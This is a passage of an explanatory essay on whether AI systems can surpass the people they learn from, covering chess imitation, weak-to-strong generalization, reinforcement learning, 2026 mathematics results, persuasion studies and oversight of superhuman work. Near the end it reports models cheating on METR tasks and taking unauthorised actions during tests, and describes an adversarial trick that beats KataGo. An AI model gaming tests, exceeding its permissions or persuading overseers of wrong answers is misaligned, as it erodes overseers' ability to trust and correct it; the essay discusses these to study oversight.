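Zhang and colleagues tested this with real games from the website Lichess, which had about a billion from January to October 2023. They trained several models, each with 50 million parameters, to predict the next move. One was trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The models received each game as text, without the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

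At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500. The model capped at 1000 was rated about 1450, and under the usual rating formula a player 450 points ahead scores about 93 percent against the weaker player. The advantage disappeared at higher temperatures.

The ratings are indirect because the models played the chess program Stockfish, at three levels of difficulty, instead of people. The researchers estimated Stockfish's ratings from games against programs that imitate human players. But the uncertainty in those estimates was about 45 to 60 points, which is small compared with 450.

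The improvement came mostly from a few positions in each game. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning for the model capped at 1000 by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This is as expected if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and occasionally blunder. Different players blunder in different positions, so the vote removes many of the blunders.

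The model capped at 1500 didn't surpass that rating. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes more random mistakes, but that the gap between 1500 and 2000 isn't just carelessness. A player rated 2000 knows things that weaker players don't, and a vote among weaker players can't supply knowledge that none of them has.

To test this, the researchers measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that came up often. A position scores 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. The average score fell as the cap rose, so the better players agreed more and left less for a vote to correct. That fits the explanation, but the test compared only three groups of players, and it covered few positions from the middle of the game because most of those occur only once.

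The experiment refutes the claim that an imitator can at best equal the people it imitates, though only at a modest level, since 1500 is far below a master's rating. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could find.

### Combining what different people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform every person it learned from: denoising, selection and generalization. The paper tests each on a large collection of facts about invented people and places, so the language models couldn't have encountered them before.

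*Denoising* is the vote among players described above. To test it, the researchers created simulated experts who each knew a random share of the facts and held a false belief about each of the others. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20 percent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 percent of the questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as the experts.

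A vote among people who are usually wrong can still be right most of the time, because the true answer only needs more votes than any other answer. On a typical fact in Abreu and colleagues' experiment, about 20 experts gave the true answer, and the other 80 were wrong in many different ways. If there were 200 plausible wrong answers, each would get less than one vote on average. But if there are only two possible answers, voting among machines that are usually wrong makes matters worse, because all the wrong machines agree.

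*Selection* removes the assumption that every expert writes equally often about everything. In the earlier example, the lawyer scored 90 in law and 20 in medicine, and the doctor had the opposite scores. If each wrote half of the texts on both subjects, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 would score 55 in each, or 110 in total, the same as either expert. If the lawyer instead wrote 90 percent of the legal texts and the doctor 90 percent of the medical ones, the imitator would score 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 20 = 83 in each subject. Its total of 166 would beat both experts without any vote.

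To test selection, Abreu and colleagues gave each expert knowledge of particular areas, amounting to 1 or 10 percent of all the facts. With enough experts who wrote mainly about what they knew, the model became almost perfectly accurate. Its accuracy fell when the experts wrote more about what they didn't know.

*Generalization* means answering questions that none of the experts could answer. Suppose one expert knows that a botanist works at a certain institute, and another knows which city the institute is in. Neither can say which city the botanist works in, but a model that has learned from both might. After training on 80,000 examples of two-step facts that a single expert knew, a larger language model correctly answered 34 percent of the questions that combined two experts' knowledge, compared with 20 percent for simple guessing strategies. When the model wrote down the intermediate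 step (here, the institute) before answering, it got more than 60 percent right, because each step was then a fact that some expert had known.

So a model trained only to imitate can tell people something that none of them knew. It surpasses each of its makers but not all of them working together, because the two experts could have worked out the botanist's city by talking to each other, though in practice many experts never meet. Abreu and colleagues also leave out what they call skill discovery, which presumably means finding something that doesn't follow from what the experts know between them.

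### Mistakes that many authors share

The conclusion that a machine inherits its makers' flaws is partly right for models trained on human writing. A model can avoid the mistakes that writers make independently, but it tends to keep the ones they share. If 70 of 100 writers believe the same falsehood and 30 know the truth, a model trained on their work repeats the falsehood 70 percent of the time at temperature 1. At a temperature near zero, it repeats the falsehood every time, which makes it more consistently wrong than the group it learned from.

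Adding more writers of the same kind doesn't help, because they share the misconception, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers made some of the same mistakes as one another.

Selection can sometimes help a model learn the truth when only a minority of authors know it. If the 30 authors who know it write five texts each on the subject and the other 70 write one each, the training data contains 150 correct texts and 70 wrong ones. For this reason, Abreu and colleagues present selection as the remedy for common misconceptions. It is least likely to work where confident people who are wrong write as much as those who are right.

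### Students of a weaker teacher

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model at the level of GPT-4 to do a task using only the predictions of a model at the level of GPT-2. The stronger model did better at the task than the weaker one. Researchers call this *weak-to-strong generalization*.

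Burns and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the two models the student recovered. If the teacher scores 60, and the strong model would score 90 after training on correct answers, a student that scores 75 has recovered half the gap. In the experiments, the students recovered a substantial part of the gap. This matters because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves, as the weak teacher did.

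The strong model had already learned from a vast amount of human writing. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains the effect as drawing out knowledge that the strong model already has. The effect appears even when training leaves the strong model's internal representations fixed. If this existing knowledge is the main explanation, the experiment shows that a student can surpass the teacher that labels its examples, but not that it can surpass everyone it learned from.

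A student can also improve on a teacher by failing to copy the teacher's mistakes. Suppose the correct answer is always twice the question, and for the questions 1, 2, 3 and 4 a teacher gives the answers 3, 3, 5 and 9, each wrong by 1. A student who finds the straight line that best fits these answers gets exactly *y* = 2*x*, and so is right about all four. This works because the errors cancel out and no straight line can pass through all four points. A student allowed to draw any curve would pass through all of them and copy every mistake.

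Recent mathematical work studies this effect in simple models. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), the student is a wider network than the teacher and learns only from the teacher's predictions. It can surpass the teacher if training stops before it has copied too many of the teacher's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* examines whether the student needs any advantage over the teacher. In one case, the teacher and student are the same kind of model, but the student sees too few examples to reproduce the teacher exactly.

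This has limits. If the teacher in the example had always given answers that were one too high, the best line would have been *y* = 2*x* + 1, and the student would have copied the error. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) examines when a student's error can shrink faster than its teacher's as the amount of data grows. In the kind of model it analyses, a student with well-chosen settings can always achieve this when the teacher's error comes mostly from chance variation in its training sample. When the error is mostly systematic, a student can achieve it only in some cases, and no student can if the teacher is already tuned as well as possible.

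*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that directly copying weaker models pulls a strong model down towards their level and damages its general ability. The paper instead proposes comparing two weak models, one better at the task than the other, and training the strong model on the difference between them. The strong model then learns which direction to improve in without becoming as weak as either.

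### Does reinforcement learning add new ability?

Developers now usually follow imitation with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. Reinforcement learning doesn't reward a model for resembling people, so it seems to avoid the argument about imitation. A sceptic can reply that it only brings out what the *base model*, the model before reinforcement learning, learned from people.

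Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found strong evidence for the sceptic. They measured how many problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, which researchers call *pass@k*. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has about a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

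Trained models did better than their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of one set of mathematics problems than its trained version. In another test, the success rate on the practice problems rose during training from 26 to 42.5 percent for a single attempt, but fell for 256 attempts.

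An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen. The base model solves problem A 5 percent of the time and problem B 2 percent. Training reinforces what has worked most often, so the trained model solves A 90 percent of the time and B never. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 3.5 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only A.

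Lucky guesses could explain such results, so Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions. They checked 25 school mathematics problems that the base model rarely solved, and for 24 of them they found at least one solution with sound reasoning. They also found that *distillation*, which here means training on long worked solutions by a stronger model, did widen the range of problems a model could solve.

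*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar finding for a small model. It examined 29 problems that the model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, and the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the early gain came from learning to put answers in the required format. But 2,000 further steps of training raised accuracy from 30 to 41 percent, which the paper considers a modest but real gain in reasoning. ProRL, another 2025 paper, had already argued that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve if it continues long enough.

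Even if Yue and colleagues are right about all such training, their result doesn't support the ceiling premise. A person who solves a problem every time is better at it than one who succeeds once in 256 attempts, and the same is true of a machine. The base model's limits also aren't set by what people can do. With enough attempts, even random typing would produce any proof, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, just as Ashby's air molecules produce true equations. So a solution that a base model could have produced may be one that no person knew.

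### Why some problems teach the model nothing

The newer studies explain much of the disagreement by how hard the practice problems are. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, and the program compares each attempt's reward *r*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with the average for the group. The strength of the correction is

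(*r* − average of *r*) ÷ (standard deviation of *r*)

plus a tiny constant in the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the correct attempt gets about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4, so training makes the correct solution likelier. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every correction is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the hardest problems, from which the model has most to learn, therefore teach it nothing. AlphaZero avoided this difficulty because it played itself, so every game that wasn't a draw had a winner to learn from.

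A model can get around the problem by practising on tasks it can only just do. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained a small model from scratch on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 steps, so they knew exactly what it had seen. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length made the model more reliable at them, but didn't increase the number it could solve when given 128 attempts at each. When the model practised on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which it could solve occasionally, it got better at those and at problems with 15 to 20 steps, which it had almost never solved before. They concluded that each side of the dispute had been right about a different range of difficulty.

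Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested small language models on combining two operations on five-digit numbers. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order to 48213, they give 82134 and then 12134. All three models could do each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the test problems that combined them. Reinforcement learning made no difference for two of the models. The third, which had occasionally solved a few of the practice problems before training began, improved from 0 to 48 percent.

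After training on just 100 examples of combined operations, one of the two models that had failed to improve solved 6 percent of the problems on a single attempt, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 45 percent. Reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to build on. *Select and Improve* (2026) likewise found that it could extend a model's skill at combining steps to longer chains, but only if earlier training had included some combinations. This conflicts with a 2025 experiment in which models learned combinations from reinforcement learning alone. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning improved at familiar kinds of mathematics problems but still scored close to zero in most cases where the solution needed a new strategy.

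Cai and colleagues used a teacher to supply the missing successes. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model could barely solve or couldn't solve in 256 attempts, showed it the teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it slightly. The teacher can't account for all of the new ability, because 20 worked solutions a round can't contain the answers to the test problems. The model must have applied what it learned to other cases.

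Reinforcement learning can therefore take a model beyond what its base model could do in a realistic number of attempts, but it does so reliably only when the model starts close enough to succeed now and then. Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and several used artificial problems. They show that such gains are possible, but we can't determine from them how much of a leading model's ability came from reinforcement learning.

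### Training on a model's own output

Models now write a lot of the text that later models learn from. If each model is trained only on the previous model's output, mistakes can build up and rare knowledge can disappear. Researchers call this *model collapse*.

Suppose one text in 100 mentions a rare fact, and a model that has learned this proportion exactly writes 100 texts to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If that happens and nobody adds human writing, later models can't learn the fact. Knowledge can be lost this way by chance even when the model makes no error, and each new generation risks losing more.

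A low temperature speeds this up. If all of a model's texts repeat a falsehood that only 70 percent of human authors believed, those texts give the next model no evidence that anyone disagreed. A low temperature can therefore remove scattered errors in one generation but make a shared error permanent in the next.

Filtering can reverse the effect. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems right, and a checker passes every correct answer but only 5 percent of the wrong ones. A successor trained on the answers that pass learns from 60 correct answers and, on average, 2 wrong ones, so about 97 percent of its examples are correct. Reinforcement learning filters a model's own attempts similarly. However, the loss of rare solutions that Yue and colleagues observed suggests that filtering doesn't entirely prevent a model's range from narrowing.

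*Trust Functions* (2026) filters the answers of weak teachers. It predicts from the teacher's internal activity which answers are correct, and trains the student only on those. The student can then teach a stronger model, and the gains added up over several generations. Without a filter, the teacher's errors often get worse when the new questions differ from those it trained on.

The result depends on whether the filter makes the same mistakes as the model. For example, a filter that checks only the final answer will pass faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number, and training will reinforce that reasoning. When Zhang, Neubig and Yue rewarded correct intermediate steps as well as correct answers, their model reasoned more soundly and took fewer such shortcuts.

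## Where current AI systems surpass people and which human faults they keep

By late 2026, the leading AI systems had proved theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove and had out-argued champion debaters. A system's makers include the people who wrote its training text as well as its engineers. If it outperforms everyone who has tried a task, it also outperforms any of its makers who tried it.

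### Mathematics problems with known answers

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best system scored about 5 percent when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems.

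Mathematicians wrote these problems and already knew the answers, so Astra could at best match the writer of any one problem, except in speed. But they are specialists, and probably none of them could solve nearly all 43. If so, Astra surpasses each of them on the whole set but not the group combined, just as the machine in the first section outscored the lawyer and the doctor individually but not as a team.

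### Sixty-eight open problems

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of whether AI can do mathematics that no person has done. The test consists of 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked ones he considered important and difficult. A model had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

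A pre-release version of Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and four other leading models solved none. One of Astra's solutions was a counterexample that took 15 hours and cost $218. Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets, which brought Astra's total to 5 problems and the cost of all the attempts to more than $220,000. Astra disproved one conjecture in all six attempts but another in only two of four.

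Two out of 68 is better than the zero scored by every mathematician who had tried these problems, but the comparison is unfair to them because Bloom chose only problems that people had failed to solve. Suppose people and a machine each solve 90 problems out of 100 but fail on a different ten. The machine would score 10 and people 0 on a test of the ten that people failed, and the scores would be reversed on a test of the ten that the machine failed. So the Erdős test can show that a machine has solved something no person had, but not that it is better at mathematics in general.

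The test may also understate what Astra can do, because writing a proof in Lean is often much more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's conjectures, the written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. The written proof could cite an advanced theorem that the Lean version had to prove from the beginning.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the number of solved problems had risen to 17 of 68 by 29 October, with many of the solutions coming from a single release by OpenAI.

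### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In that release, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not made public. They cover 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it claims success on about 9 percent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims a full solution in 63 percent of the 372 cases and a solution to special cases in another 27 percent. About 42 percent come with a complete Lean proof, so more than 200 results have not been checked by computer.

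One of the checked results is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, wrote that the result would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics.

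The formal statement of this theorem is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the zeta function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for it to mislead. By proving the theorem, the model surpassed every number theorist who had worked on the problem, though people edited the paper to make it easier to read, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

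The unchecked results are less certain. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Leech and colleagues count 14 more proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for advanced mathematics. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious.

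Errors matter more when proofs depend on one another. One manuscript claims that no procedure can always determine whether an equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either result when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three proofs independently had a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be 73 percent.

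Mathematicians also dispute how much of this work is the machine's own. Scientific American reported experts' complaints that two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI paper used ideas from recent publications without properly citing them. Two mathematicians working on the Navier–Stokes problem alleged that OpenAI used their data and ideas in its solution. The company denies this.

These disputes are mainly about credit, but they also bear on what the machine does better than people. OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces, builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, quoted in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, believes that "ten Balabans" would have finished the proof by the 1990s. The model completed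 a proof that nobody else had, but if Witten is right, its advantage over people in this case was mostly the amount of difficult work it could do, and less the originality of its ideas.

### Whether the computer checked the right theorem

Like the compiler proofs described earlier, a valid Lean proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. It also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct, because the paper's argument may differ from the one in the code.

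In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked Astra to turn a faulty proof into Lean. The proof was meant to show that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and it claimed that the expression equals (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². But at *x* = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. Astra produced a valid Lean proof using the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Anyone who took the Lean proof as confirmation of the original argument would have been mistaken.

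Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. In one, the paper claims that four extra derivatives are enough to control a certain quantity, while the Lean code uses five and so proves something weaker. They accept that the code establishes the main theorem, but argue that it gives no assurance that the paper is right. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

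OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory exists as rigorous mathematics, which is part of a problem with a $1 million prize. A committee of five physicists accepted the claim in November, though they said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formal statement of OpenAI's theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed.

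Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, still objects. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official description of the prize problem excludes this kind of existence proof unless it comes with further results, which he says OpenAI has not supplied. A proof checker can't settle a disagreement about what the problem requires.

### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from the world championships. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even though the experts could choose their issues and research them beforehand, had hours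 of live practice and could win bonuses of £1,000.

In one experiment, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for the charity Save the Children. This is better evidence than a questionnaire because people gave real money rather than just saying what they believed. But all the conversations were in text, and canvassers presumably do most of their work face to face, where a friendly manner may count for more.

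Much of the AI's advantage came from producing more information more quickly. When the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length, coached experts could match it. Being able to bring up more relevant facts in ten minutes still makes the AI a better persuader, but this comparison suggests that, word for word, its arguments were no better than a well-prepared expert's.

Persuading people is also different from being right. A model trained only to change people's minds would earn the same score for a false claim as for an equally convincing true one.

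### Original research

AI systems have done less well at research that has no proof to check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave systems running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The systems did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

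Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when somebody else answers their question. Newer models might do better. Still, writing and running the code for an experiment is a large part of the work, and a machine can do it well without being able to judge whether the experiment answers the question.

### A superhuman Go program that amateurs can beat

KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly by playing itself, as AlphaGo Zero did, and it is stronger than any professional when it has enough time to search ahead. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

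Ordinary amateurs can beat the opponent, but it beats KataGo with a trick. It lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then gradually surrounds the resulting ring of KataGo's stones from outside. In Go, a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo misjudges the danger to a ring-shaped group and responds too late to save it. A reasonably experienced human player would see the threat much earlier.

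People can learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a co-author of the paper, used it without a computer's help and won more than 90 percent of his games against a KataGo program on a public Go server. The trick also worked against other leading Go programs.

KataGo had played millions of games, but only against versions of itself. If neither player knows how to attack a ring of stones, neither learns that rings are dangerous. Whitworth's twisted plates fitted one another for a similar reason. A new kind of opponent exposed KataGo's weakness, as turning the plates exposed their twist.

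KataGo's developers tried to fix the fault by adding positions with rings to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training the program repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different kind of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the same trick.

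KataGo still surpasses professionals, since it wins far more often than they do against opponents who play ordinary good Go. But a record in ordinary games doesn't show how a program will do when somebody deliberately looks for cases where it fails. KataGo also didn't get this fault from its makers, since many of them would have seen that the ring was in danger.

### How a fault in the goal gets into the machine

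The ceiling premise fails, but there is a better argument from the limits of makers to the faults of machines:

1. People choose the goal, score or test that developers use to train or judge a machine.
2. Some of these choices contain mistakes that nobody has noticed.
3. Training adjusts the machine towards whatever earns a high score, including where the score is mistaken.
4. So the machine will tend to do the wrong thing where the score rewards it, and greater skill at earning the score will not correct this.

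This argument sets no limit on how skilful a machine can become, and more skill can make the problem worse. Suppose a hospital judges a scheduling program by how long patients wait after they register. One in a hundred possible schedules gets a nearly perfect score by making patients queue outside before they can register. A program that tries 10 schedules at random and keeps the best has about a 10 percent chance of finding one of these, while a program that tries 500 has a 99 percent chance.

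*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software used in American medicine to select patients for extra care. Its designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but they trained it to predict how much each patient would cost. Because of unequal access to care, the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were just as ill. The software therefore gave Black patients lower scores, although it didn't use race as an input. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

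Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped. Suppose two patients are equally ill, and the health system will spend $5,000 on one and $3,000 on the other. A program that predicted both figures exactly would meet its specification perfectly and still rank the second patient lower. This case supports the inherited-flaw conclusion much better than an invented investment fund does, because the software reproduced a particular unfairness in how people had treated patients. The unfairness entered through the choice of what to predict, and the designers corrected most of the bias by changing that choice.

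A faulty test can also reject good work. Developers long compared AI models using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4 percent of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole set.

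If a problem's hidden test requires a function to have a certain name and the instructions never mention it, even the best programmer can only guess. A model that saw the published solution during training, however, may remember the name and pass. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems, so a higher score on those may reflect better memory rather than better programming. FrontierMath had faults as well, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a revision that addressed errors in 42 percent of all the benchmark's problems.

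Scores are also hard to interpret when a model cheats. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how many hours they take a skilled person, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if the same behaviour counted as success. METR considers neither figure robust.

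Cheating on a test is fairly harmless, but the same tendency can cause damage elsewhere. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had taken unauthorised actions during tests.

### Machines that find people's mistakes

Someone who expects machines to become free of human faults could reply that a sufficiently capable machine will find the mistakes in its own goals and tests. Machines already find mistakes that people have missed. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the company Axiom Math used AI to translate the classification of finite simple groups into Lean. The proof of this theorem covers tens of thousands of pages, and no person had fully understood it. Axiom says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers along the way, all minor and correctable. The papers' authors and reviewers had presumably overlooked them.

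Astra also found a mismatch in OpenAI's own work. Bastounis and colleagues told it which part of the Navier–Stokes paper worried them and asked it to compare the text with the Lean code. In less than four minutes, it found that one used four extra derivatives and the other five. Even knowing where to look, most people would have taken much longer to compare the two by hand.

AI checking isn't always reliable. In May 2026, researchers at Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, but the translations were full of errors. But in September, Anthropic's systems produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Experts accepted the proof, and by November the company said it could do the same work in 30 hours.

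In all these cases, the machine had something definite to compare the work with. It could check whether a step in a proof followed from the earlier ones, or whether two versions of an estimate agreed. A machine could also have found the fault in the hospital software by comparing each patient's predicted cost with the number of illnesses in their medical record, which is roughly what Obermeyer and colleagues did. But this comparison reveals a fault only to someone who thinks extra care should go to the sickest patients. An insurer that wanted to identify the most expensive patients would find nothing wrong with the software.

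A machine can help people notice that a score doesn't match what they want, as long as there is other evidence of what they want. It might learn a lot about their goals from what they write and how they react to its mistakes. If the evidence is wrong, or people disagree about the goal, better checking won't settle whose view the machine should follow.

### Checking work that nobody can do

The physicists who examined the Yang–Mills proof could accept it without fully understanding it, because the proof assistant Lean had checked the steps and they only had to check the statement. Most work that matters has no equivalent checker. A machine might propose a tax reform or a city plan, and the people who have to approve it may be worse than the machine at judging such proposals.

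People can sometimes judge a machine's work by waiting for the outcome. A clinical trial can show that a drug works even if no chemist understands how a machine designed it. This is probably the best available check when the test is fairly quick and a failure does limited harm. These conditions often don't hold for government policies.

Another method is to mix in questions whose answers the testers already know. Suppose a machine answers 200 such questions without a mistake. If its true error rate were 1.5 percent, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of doing that, since 0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that its error rate on questions of that kind is below 1.5 percent. But the questions they care about may be of a different kind, because nobody knows the answers to those. KataGo would have passed a test of ordinary games almost perfectly. A better test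 would also include cases that an opponent had chosen to make the machine fail, though KataGo's defences failed repeatedly, which shows that withstanding one round of attacks doesn't guarantee withstanding the next.

Experts can also read the machine's reasons and decide whether they are convinced. Kirgis and colleagues relied on experts' judgement, and it worked well enough for the original authors to reject two unsatisfactory results. But those authors knew more about their questions than the machine did. In the persuasion experiments, AI out-argued champion debaters, so a machine that knows more than its judges may be able to convince them of a wrong answer. Requiring it to be brief might help, since coached experts could match the AI when it had to write short messages at human speed. But those experts were trying to persuade other people, and the same limits may not protect a judge.

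Machines can check one another's work too. This is cheap and may catch many mistakes that a tired human reader would miss, but not mistakes caused by a weakness the machines share, as the leading Go programs do. A weaker but trusted model could also supervise a stronger one. The experiments with weak teachers are encouraging, but the researchers knew the right answers and could measure how well the student did.

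Even in mathematics, a proof checker cannot show which theorems matter. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions in OpenAI's October release were so specific that they doubted anyone at the company had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. A computer can confirm that the answer to such a question is correct, but people have to understand the answer to decide whether it matters. Infobae reports that one mathematician could not follow the model's paper on one of his favourite problems.
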